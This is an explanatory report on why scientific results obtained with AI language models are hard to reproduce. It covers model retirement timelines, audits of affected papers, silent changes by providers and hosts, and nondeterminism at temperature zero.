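# Why AI-based scientific results are hard to reproduce when models change faster than papers are checked

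## What it takes to reproduce a result that came from an AI model

A scientific result is reproducible when other people can run the same experiment and get the same outcome. In computational research, this has mostly meant having the authors' data and code. Many papers now also depend on an AI model, most often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or actions in response to a prompt. A company often owns the model and runs it on its own machines, so someone checking the result can have all the data and code but not the model that produced it. The model may also give different answers to the same question on different runs.

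### Two words that authors swap

Reproducing a result here means running the same experiment again with the same model, data and settings to see whether the result is the same. Replicating it means testing the same claim with a new experiment, for example on a newer model or fresh data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction. It says reproducibility requires the "same input data, computational steps, methods, code, and conditions of analysis", while replicability concerns separate studies of the same question, each with its own data.

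The distinction between reproduction and replication matters most when a check fails. A failed reproduction means something is wrong with the original or missing from its description. A failed replication is harder to interpret because the claim may be false, or it may be true of the old model but not the new one, and finding out which takes more work.

The literature uses "replicated" and "reproduced" inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. It took its original definitions of the two terms from a vocabulary for physical measurements, and according to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), they contradicted an older convention among computational scientists. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) then swapped the definitions. A "Results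 Replicated" badge awarded in April 2020 therefore means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge awarded in June 2020.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, reverse the two terms. They use "replicability" when the data, code and model are all the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data. They add "robustness" for cases where the data stay the same but the LLM, its version or the prompt changes. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) quotes the current ACM definitions and then treats the two terms as interchangeable. It is safest to ignore the label and look at what each study held fixed.

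### What the model does in the paper

How much a checker needs to reproduce a result depends on the model's role. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types of study in software engineering alone, including those that use LLMs as annotators, judges or stand-ins for human subjects. For checking, it is enough to distinguish three broader roles: the object studied, an instrument and a discoverer.

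When a paper studies the model itself, it reports a result such as "this model answers 70% of exam questions". *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, gives an example. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a science exam of 198 multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompt and the sampling settings. That six-point range is about twelve questions, and scores varied within it even when Epoch AI changed nothing. Because the claim is about one particular model, a checker needs that exact model and everything that went into questioning it to reproduce the score.

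A model serves as an instrument when researchers use it to label, rate or predict data and their conclusion is about something other than the model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, for example, used Google's Gemma 4 to label texts for a task on political advertising. A checker can redo the statistics from the saved labels without running a model, but that doesn't check the labels themselves. Checking those requires either the original model and prompt or a sample of the same texts labelled by human experts. This matters because, across three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement could flip the sign of a regression coefficient, turning a positive relationship into a negative one.

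A model acts as a discoverer when it finds a proof, a molecule or a software flaw. One example is Google's Co-Scientist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as a set of agents that generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Someone who doubts one of these hypotheses can test it in a laboratory without using Co-Scientist. The work needed to check a discovery varies enormously by field. Checking a proof requires only formal rules, whereas checking a predicted protein function means building the protein and testing it in a living system, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

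A paper that announces a discovery made with an AI system may well make two kinds of claim. One is about the discovery itself, such as "this molecule binds to that protein," which any laboratory with the right equipment can test. The other is about the system, such as "our system finds such molecules nine times out of ten," which researchers can test only if they have the system. Either claim can be true even if the other is false.

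### The parts of a model run

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while people use the model. Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss or Gemma. Its training data may still be secret, and Baltes and colleagues note that this is often so even for models called "open". The company keeps the weights of a closed model, and outsiders send text to the provider's service and get text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

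Providers of closed models offer snapshots, which are fixed versions, and aliases, which are general names that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the model's most recent dated snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two releases. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, so a methods section that gives only "GPT-5.6" names an alias rather than a fixed version.

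The prompt is the text that the model receives: instructions, the question or document, sometimes worked examples. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it knows, and the software draws one of them at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. When $T$ is close to zero the highest-scoring token nearly always wins. At higher values less likely tokens get through more often, and one different token early in an answer can send the rest of it somewhere else. This drawing is what "sampling" refers to. Many newer models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much working the model does before it answers. Researchers who never touch it still get some value, namely the provider's default, which for OpenAI's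 GPT-5.5 is "medium".

The model may also run inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and further instructions. For example, a scaffold for programming tasks lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. The configuration of a run is everything chosen for it, including the snapshot, prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools and scaffold.

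### What has to stay fixed

Put together, a result from a model looks like this:

$$\text{result} = f(\text{weights},\ \text{serving software},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{sampling},\ \text{input data},\ \text{scoring rule})$$

Serving software runs the model's weights and handles what passes between them and the user. At Anthropic, it includes a request router, safety classifiers and the sampling logic, all of which can change while the weights stay the same. The input data are the exam questions or the texts to label. The scoring rule turns the model's raw answers into the number in the paper.

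The prompt and settings used to run a model sometimes have little effect on its results. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt templates, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1, yet on this exam the wording seems to have fairly little effect on recent reasoning models. However, Baltes and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The effect depends on the model and the task, and a checker cannot know beforehand whether it will be large or small.

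Scaffolds have a larger and more consistent effect. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Serving software can also distort results. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through several hosting companies, one of them never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Anyone comparing low and high effort through that host would have wrongly concluded that effort makes no difference.

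Even the input data and the scoring rule can vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble, so two scores on the same test can cover different sets of problems. A short program can pick out the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but a second LLM often grades longer answers. Then $f$ contains another model, with its own weights, prompt and sampling, and a checker has two sets of inputs to recover. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) calls such a model a "methodologic LLM" and asks authors to publish its prompts too.

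Ordinary statistical software has the same kind of inputs. The difference lies in who can store them.

| Input | Versioned statistical software | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (or the package itself) | Anyone can archive the version | Anyone can download and keep the file | Only the provider has them |
| Serving software | Archive it with the operating system | Archive it; hardware can still cause small differences | Only the provider has it |
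| Prompt (or script) | Authors can keep it | Authors can keep it | Authors can keep it |
| Scaffold | Usually none | Authors can keep their own | Authors can keep their own, but not one that the provider hosts |
| Sampling | A fixed seed repeats the random draws | Settings and seed; small differences may remain | Settings, where the provider exposes them; no guarantee of identical output |
| Input data | Authors can keep them, subject to privacy and copyright | Same | Same |
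| Scoring rule | Authors can keep it | Authors can keep it, unless a closed model does the grading | Same |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, and the same seed gives the same draws. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that social scientists have long used seeds to make even random procedures, such as resampling a dataset thousands of times, give the same result on every run. That is why the National Academies could write in 2019 that a reproduction should in many cases match the original almost bit for bit. Some language models still meet this standard. An encoder such as RoBERTa, which labels text but doesn't generate it, gives the same output for the same input once the seed and software environment are fixed.

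For a model that writes its answers, "the same result" needs a looser meaning. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose treating each run as one draw from a distribution. The original researchers run the task several times and report the mean and the spread, and a rerun succeeds if it lands within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the reported mean. Their three runs of Gemma 4 on the advertising task can illustrate this. The model's F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the true cases it found) were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation about 0.001, which gives a band from roughly 0.511 to 0.515. A substitute model that scored 0.53 would fall well outside that band, although three runs are very few for estimating a spread.

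The gpt-oss exam is a much less sensitive test. If scores vary between 74% and 80% with nothing changed, a replacement model that is two points worse will probably go unnoticed. A measurement can also be very stable without being very accurate, like the F1 of 0.51 here.

### How common such use is

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists reported using some form of AI every day, and only 7.2% used it rarely or never, according to Hall. The specialised models, which predict, generate and classify data within one field, were about as widely used as coding assistants, which suggests that using AI as a scientific instrument is already ordinary.

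These numbers are probably somewhat high. Google and Google DeepMind led the study, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes. Daily use also doesn't mean that a scientist's published results depend on a model. If an LLM only tidied up the manuscript, a checker has no LLM step to rerun, and saved analysis code runs without the LLM that wrote it. The survey does not separate these uses from those where the model's output is the evidence.

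Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Codreanu. But they do this while they still have the model, their prompts and their settings. Someone who reads the paper a year later may not have all of them.

A provider can retire a snapshot, and then nobody outside the company can run it. It can also change the serving software or point an alias to a new snapshot, while the name printed in the paper stays the same. A newer model may have been trained on the exam questions, in which case the exam no longer measures the same thing. A paper can leave out the prompt, the settings or the scaffold. A preprint, which is a paper made public before or without peer review, can circulate widely before anyone has tried to rerun the experiment, and peer review may not reach the experiment until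 after the model is gone.

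## How long a model lasts compared with how long a paper takes

Outsiders can rerun an experiment on a closed model only while the provider still serves the snapshot that the authors used. By the time the paper comes out, much of the period between the snapshot's release and its retirement has passed, and sometimes the provider has already retired it.

### From release to retirement

Providers describe similar stages in a model's life. A new model is active until the provider deprecates it, which means announcing an end date and recommending a replacement. The deprecated model keeps working until that date. Anthropic then retires the model, and requests to it fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI calls this last stage "shutdown".

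Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It also publishes a date for each active model and does not expect to retire the model before then. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, the date is 9 November 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. In some cases it may also provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, which could help a checker who can pay for it.

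Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and it admits that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights, but outsiders can't run a model that is only in storage.

Notice of a model's retirement used to be much shorter. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, reports 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract and describes this as an undercount. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but only for an unspecified "limited period".

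The newsletter also warned that OpenAI was committing to keep snapshots of its newer models for only three months. This was too pessimistic for at least GPT-4, whose March 2023 snapshot OpenAI served until March 2026.

### The days left for checking

A paper has its own timetable. The team runs the experiment some time after the model's release, analyses the results, writes them up and submits. Then come review, revision and publication. The time left for anyone else to rerun the experiment is

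$$t_{\text{left}} = L - a - s - r$$

where $L$ is the model's lifetime from release to retirement, $a$ is the model's age when the team runs the experiment, $s$ is the time from the experiment to submission, and $r$ is the time from submission to publication.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes a good example. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, give its dates: Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024, announced its retirement on 13 August 2025 and retired it on 28 October 2025. That is a lifetime of 495 days. Suppose a team runs its experiment when the model is 60 days old, needs 150 days to finish the study and write it up, and waits 240 days for review and publication. These delays are invented. The paper then appears on 13 September 2025, and

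$$495 - 60 - 150 - 240 = 45 \text{ days}$$

remain. In those 45 days a checker has to notice the paper, obtain its data and code, and run everything.

Anthropic released an updated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and retired it 371 days later, on the same day as the older snapshot. With the same delays, a paper based on the updated snapshot would come out 79 days after the model was retired. If a reviewer asked for another experiment during those 79 days, the authors would have to run it on a different model.

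Lifetimes vary widely between models. The table below applies the same 450-day delay to several of them. The lifetimes are calculated from dates given by Dong and colleagues and by the providers. For some models, the release date comes from the snapshot's name and may be a few days off.

| Model | Released | Stopped, or due to stop | Lifetime (days) | Left after 450 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | −394 |
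| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 137 | −313 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 | −85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | −23 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 82 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 441 |
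| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 778 |

The top row is extreme, but it may not stay unusual. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests for it were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that waited 60 days before starting would have found the model already gone. Gemini 4 Argon will last about as long. Google released it on 13 October and will redirect requests for it to another model from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices.

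In the formula, each day of the model's age at the start of a study shortens the time left for checking by one day, just as a day of review does. So a careful team that chooses an established closed model, whose quirks others have already found, leaves less time for checking than a team that starts on release day. If the team in the example had started when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 200 days old, its paper would have appeared 95 days after the model was retired. Posting a preprint at submission would let outsiders start checking 240 days earlier.

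### How much published work is affected

Dong and colleagues counted how often this has already happened in research on language technology. They took 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 from the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to list the models that each paper's authors had run, leaving out those they only cited. The extraction was 94.6% accurate in a hand check of 100 papers. They then looked up the official dates for every closed model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and recorded its status on 24 June 2026.

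They found 20,575 papers that used at least one closed model from the three providers. Of these, 14,723 (71.6%) used a version that the provider had since deprecated, and 7,067 (34.3%) used one that it had shut down. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), every closed model used from these providers had been shut down.

The gap between 34.3% and 6.6% matters because if a paper compared eight models and one has disappeared, a checker can still rerun the other seven. For the 1,348 papers, nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official service, though some of these papers may also report results from open-weight models.

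Dong and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, mainly because many papers don't name their model precisely enough to match it with a date. They could date at least one model in only 17,829 of the 20,575 papers. They count the remaining papers as unaffected, even though a paper that reports only "ChatGPT" may well have used a model that is no longer available. If the undated papers resemble the dated ones, the share of papers affected rises to about 83% for deprecation and 40% for shutdown. The audit also leaves out the retirement dates of smaller closed-model providers, such as xAI.

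When a paper specifies only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues use the retirement date of the whole family, reasoning that providers usually withdraw a family all at once. But OpenAI scheduled the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 to end seven months apart, so a paper that doesn't specify the snapshot could be misclassified, and these errors could push the numbers either way.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to identify the models named in 61,077 abstracts from a search of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The 50 most common models had 8,931 mentions across 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. In 41.6% of these mentions, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years afterwards.

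Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives March 2026 as the end of the search, and the methods section gives July. March is probably right, because the yearly totals add up to 8,931 with only the first quarter of 2026 included. The text counts 182 papers that used GPT-5, while the table has 170. The time from publication to retirement is a median of 538 days in the abstract and a mean of 546 in the text. These differences don't change the overall findings. Totals here come from the text, and counts for individual models come from the table.

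Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in 172 of these papers, 57 of which came out after Anthropic had retired it. The average paper appeared when the June 2024 snapshot was 397 days old, 98 days before retirement. The invented delays above, which put publication at day 450, are therefore slightly slow for biomedicine. The average will shift as later papers appear, since the search ended only five months after the retirement. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 43 of 101 papers appeared after the model had been retired.

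The table in Wolfrath and colleagues also shows no papers published after GPT-3.5 Turbo was retired, which can't be quite right, because they gave every mention of the model the retirement date of its last snapshot, 23 October 2026. OpenAI shut down the two snapshots from the first half of 2023 in September 2024, so any study that used one of them and took more than about a year to publish came out after its snapshot was gone. The true share is therefore probably higher than 41.6%.

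### Whether the announced retirements happened

Wolfrath and colleagues had to rely on announced dates for many models, and these can change. The dates for several of the biggest models fell between October and December 2026. The table is current as of 5 December.

| Model | Papers in the biomedical audit | Date in the audit | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 | 2,466, 1,256, 102 and 96 | 23 October | No longer among OpenAI's upcoming shutdowns |
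| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 October | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December | Still due on that date |

In August, OpenAI still listed the four models in the top row for shutdown on 23 October. By November it had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns, so it probably shut all four down that day as planned. These models account for 3,920 of the 8,931 mentions in the audit, or 44%.

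It also makes the one-third figure from Dong and colleagues out of date. Their list includes more than a dozen model versions that were deprecated in June but still running. Nearly all of these have since reached their end date or will on 11 December. The only clear exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share of papers with at least one shut-down model should therefore be close to 71.6% by the end of the year.

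In April 2026 Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 October, and its cloud service then listed the date as ["not before" 16 October](#). In September Google announced that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would keep serving them until further notice.

However, only people who had used them before could continue to do so. On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 29 days later it began sending requests for that model to a newer one.

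The restriction to past users can block independent checks, because the checker is often a new user. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer with a new project reported an error from the model while Google still listed it as available until 16 October. Researchers who had already used the model could have rerun an experiment that day that a new user could not.

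A model's end date can also depend on how people access it. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-4o left the ChatGPT website and app on 13 February 2026, with no change to the API. Researchers who typed their questions into ChatGPT therefore lost the model eleven months before those who used the API. According to another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one Google service listed 20 October 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while another had announced no date.

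GPT-4o had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their table. OpenAI has since announced that it will retire the remaining snapshots on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it states on the same page that generally available models get at least six. Counting GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would raise the 41.6% to at most about 58%, and the real figure would be somewhat lower because papers from 2024 fall outside the two-year window.

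### How long scientists keep using a model

Researchers also abandon models of their own accord. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and separated the papers that used a model in their methods from those that only mentioned it. The study defines a model's lifespan as

$$\ell = \tau^{+} - \tau^{-}$$

where $\tau^{-}$ and $\tau^{+}$ are the model's ages when yearly use rises above half its peak and when it falls back below half. This measures scientific use and has no direct connection to whether a provider still serves the model. Many of the 62 are open-weight models that anyone can still run.

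A model's use typically rises, peaks and declines, and this cycle is getting shorter. Models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Over three years, the lifespan would shrink to $0.77^3 \approx 0.46$ of its original length, so a model from 2023 would stay in wide use for less than half as long as one from 2020. Release year predicted the timing far better than a model's size, design or openness.

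The evidence is weakest for the newest models. Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts, and a model released in 2023 has only three by the end of 2025, just enough to determine the curve. The analysis also excluded models whose use was still rising, so the recent models that remained could be mostly ones that peaked early. Trišović tested for this by requiring a longer record, and the effect shrank only modestly. The study does not cover models released after 2023.

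If later models follow the 2023 pattern, the number of papers using a model would peak a year and a half, or about 550 days, after its release. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet by day 495, so the peak would come shortly after the provider had switched the model off.

### What retirement does to a finding

Researchers can still have good reason to use new models. A study of what a newly released system can do has to use that system. Dong and colleagues accept this, and they say their one-third figure partly reflects how quickly the field takes up new technology. Studying a closed model soon after its release also leaves the most time for checking.

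A finding that was correct for a model is still correct for that model after the model is retired. Dong and colleagues state that they measured only whether people can rerun experiments, so 34.3% is not the share of papers that are wrong.

Retiring a model removes a way to find mistakes in papers that used it. Researchers can then test a paper's claim only on another model, and as AI Snake Oil pointed out in the Codex case, a different answer there doesn't show that the original paper was flawed. This matters most for surprising results, where other researchers have most reason to look for an error.

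The audits themselves face this problem. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted model names with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and Trišović classified citations with GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's API will stop serving both on 14 January 2027, although Wolfrath and colleagues used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, where the date may differ. Losing access to the model won't make their 41.6% figure less accurate. Human reviewers checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96.2% accurate, and anyone can still read the same abstracts. But someone who wants to know how GPT-4o handled the other 61,000 or so will need the saved outputs, because rerunning the model may no longer be possible.

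## How a model changes while its name stays the same

A provider can change what a researcher gets from a model without changing the model's name. Two people who send the same text to the same model name a week apart may get answers from different weights, or from the same weights with different hidden instructions. Even when the provider has changed nothing, the answers can differ because the computers rounded their sums differently. The response usually doesn't show which of these happened, so someone who reruns a paper's experiment and gets a different result can't tell at first whether the paper was wrong.

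### Between the request and the answer

In the simplest case, the name is an alias and the provider points it to a new snapshot, so an unedited script calls a different model from one day to the next. Redirecting requests for a retired model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, has the same effect.

The provider can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

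The effect of a system prompt depends on the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked twenty models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, an Anthropic program that adds its own system prompt. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 18 of 22 papers as worth accepting. When Guo replaced the prompt with a single line, the model rated 13 of 23 as worth accepting. The same replacement did not change any of Claude Opus 5.5's 24 ratings.

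Safety filters can remove answers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Google's filter blocked every review that Gemini 4 Argon wrote of three papers, while two other Gemini models reviewed the same papers. The stated reason was an image in the file. Losing three of 150 papers hardly matters, but if a provider tightened a filter halfway through a study, it would change which cases the study covers.

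Some services also use a router, software that decides which model answers a request. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers might switch to lighter models at busy times or serve different variants depending on the question, though they did not observe this. Researchers can sometimes check which model answered. The programs Guo used to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models logged which model produced each answer. For Google's models, Guo could record only the name of the model requested.

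Many researchers use models hosted by a company that didn't make them, especially open-weight models, which any hosting company can run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what such a host might serve instead of the advertised model, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family and a version with extra training. *AgentProv* (2026) adds quantized copies, which are cheaper to run because the host has rounded their weights. It also cites an earlier test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 produced answers with a different distribution from the reference model's. A software fault, such as the lost reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI found at one host, could also change the distribution, so the test doesn't prove that the 11 companies cheated.

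A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as invisible in any single response. The total score would also change little. Suppose a host diverts 10% of a 200-question test to a substitute that answers 50% of questions correctly, while the advertised model would answer 70% correctly. The substitute would get four more of its 20 questions wrong, lowering the total score by two percentage points, which few researchers would notice.

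Model substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also differ in their settings. According to *AgentProv*, tests that compare text can wrongly flag an honest provider just for using a different system prompt. *AgentProv* instead compares which software tools the model chooses in set situations, and this method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

### How often hosts change a model without notice

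Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check and ran it hourly on 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They sent each model the single letter "x" and asked for one token in return, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain far more information than the token itself, since a model can keep returning the same token while assigning it a lower probability.

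The probabilities wobble even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ is the average logarithm of token $i$'s probability over one day and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ is the average over the next, the difference across $n$ tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

They flagged a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average for that service. A value of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule ignores small shifts. In laboratory tests with a less strict rule, the method could detect a model that had been trained for one extra step.

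They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 services. That is 15% of the services, over an average of only 83 days of monitoring each. The changes were unevenly spread:

| Provider | Services monitored | Combined monitoring (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
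| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. A researcher who rents such a model instead of downloading it depends on the host's software and on which copy of the model the host runs. One of the other three changes affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, while the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed no change on OpenAI's own service over the same months.

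OpenAI's record is good evidence that its dated snapshots are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that they never change. If changes occur at random, seeing no changes in 6.9 years of combined monitoring is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per service per year. The study did not cover Anthropic or Google because its method needs a service that reveals token probabilities.

Nobody confirmed what the changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A detection can result from new hardware as well as new weights, and at least one on Chutes probably came from a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

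### Why a fixed snapshot varies at temperature zero

On most services, the same snapshot sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling and should make the answers identical.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps four digits computes 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001. Language models add up long lists of numbers to score each token, and although they keep more digits, the order can still change the result.

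In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the server processes the prompt in batches of different sizes. A common explanation had been that graphics chips run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can give exactly the same result every time for a given batch of requests, but a user's request doesn't always land in the same batch. Servers process many users' requests together to save time, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can make the software group its sums differently, which changes the rounding. According to passages from the original post quoted in Willison (2025), batch size has this effect on other kinds of processor too.

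Usually the highest-scoring token is so far ahead that rounding makes no difference. But if two tokens score 14.2031 and 14.2030, a tiny error can swap them, and the model then continues from a different word. This is more likely to happen in longer answers. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, a one-token label would stay the same 99.9% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer would stay the same only 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs in the Thinking Machines experiment gave 80 different outputs.

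Eighty differently worded versions of an explanation can all reach the same conclusion. Above temperature zero, random sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those with a probability close to 0 or 1.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 outputs then matched. The fix makes the model slower, but the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

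On a shared server, making one user's output repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling eleven requests at once, which together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the total fell to about 415. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it with a fixed calculation and redoing any part that doesn't match, so that the slowdown mainly affects the requests that need repeatable output. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can decide whether repeatability is worth the slowdown, but those who use a closed model are limited to what the provider offers.

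### How much repeated runs differ

In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, published in October 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

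Voss writes that GPT-6 Sol's score held "56.5% of the time", which makes the model sound less consistent than it is. The figure is the share of papers that got the same score in all ten runs, which is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally easy to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.4% of the time would meet that standard for about 56% of them, because $0.944^{10} \approx 0.56$. Some papers are probably much harder to score than others, in which case the model would give its usual score less than 94.4% of the time on average. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of papers had scores that stayed within one point across all ten runs.

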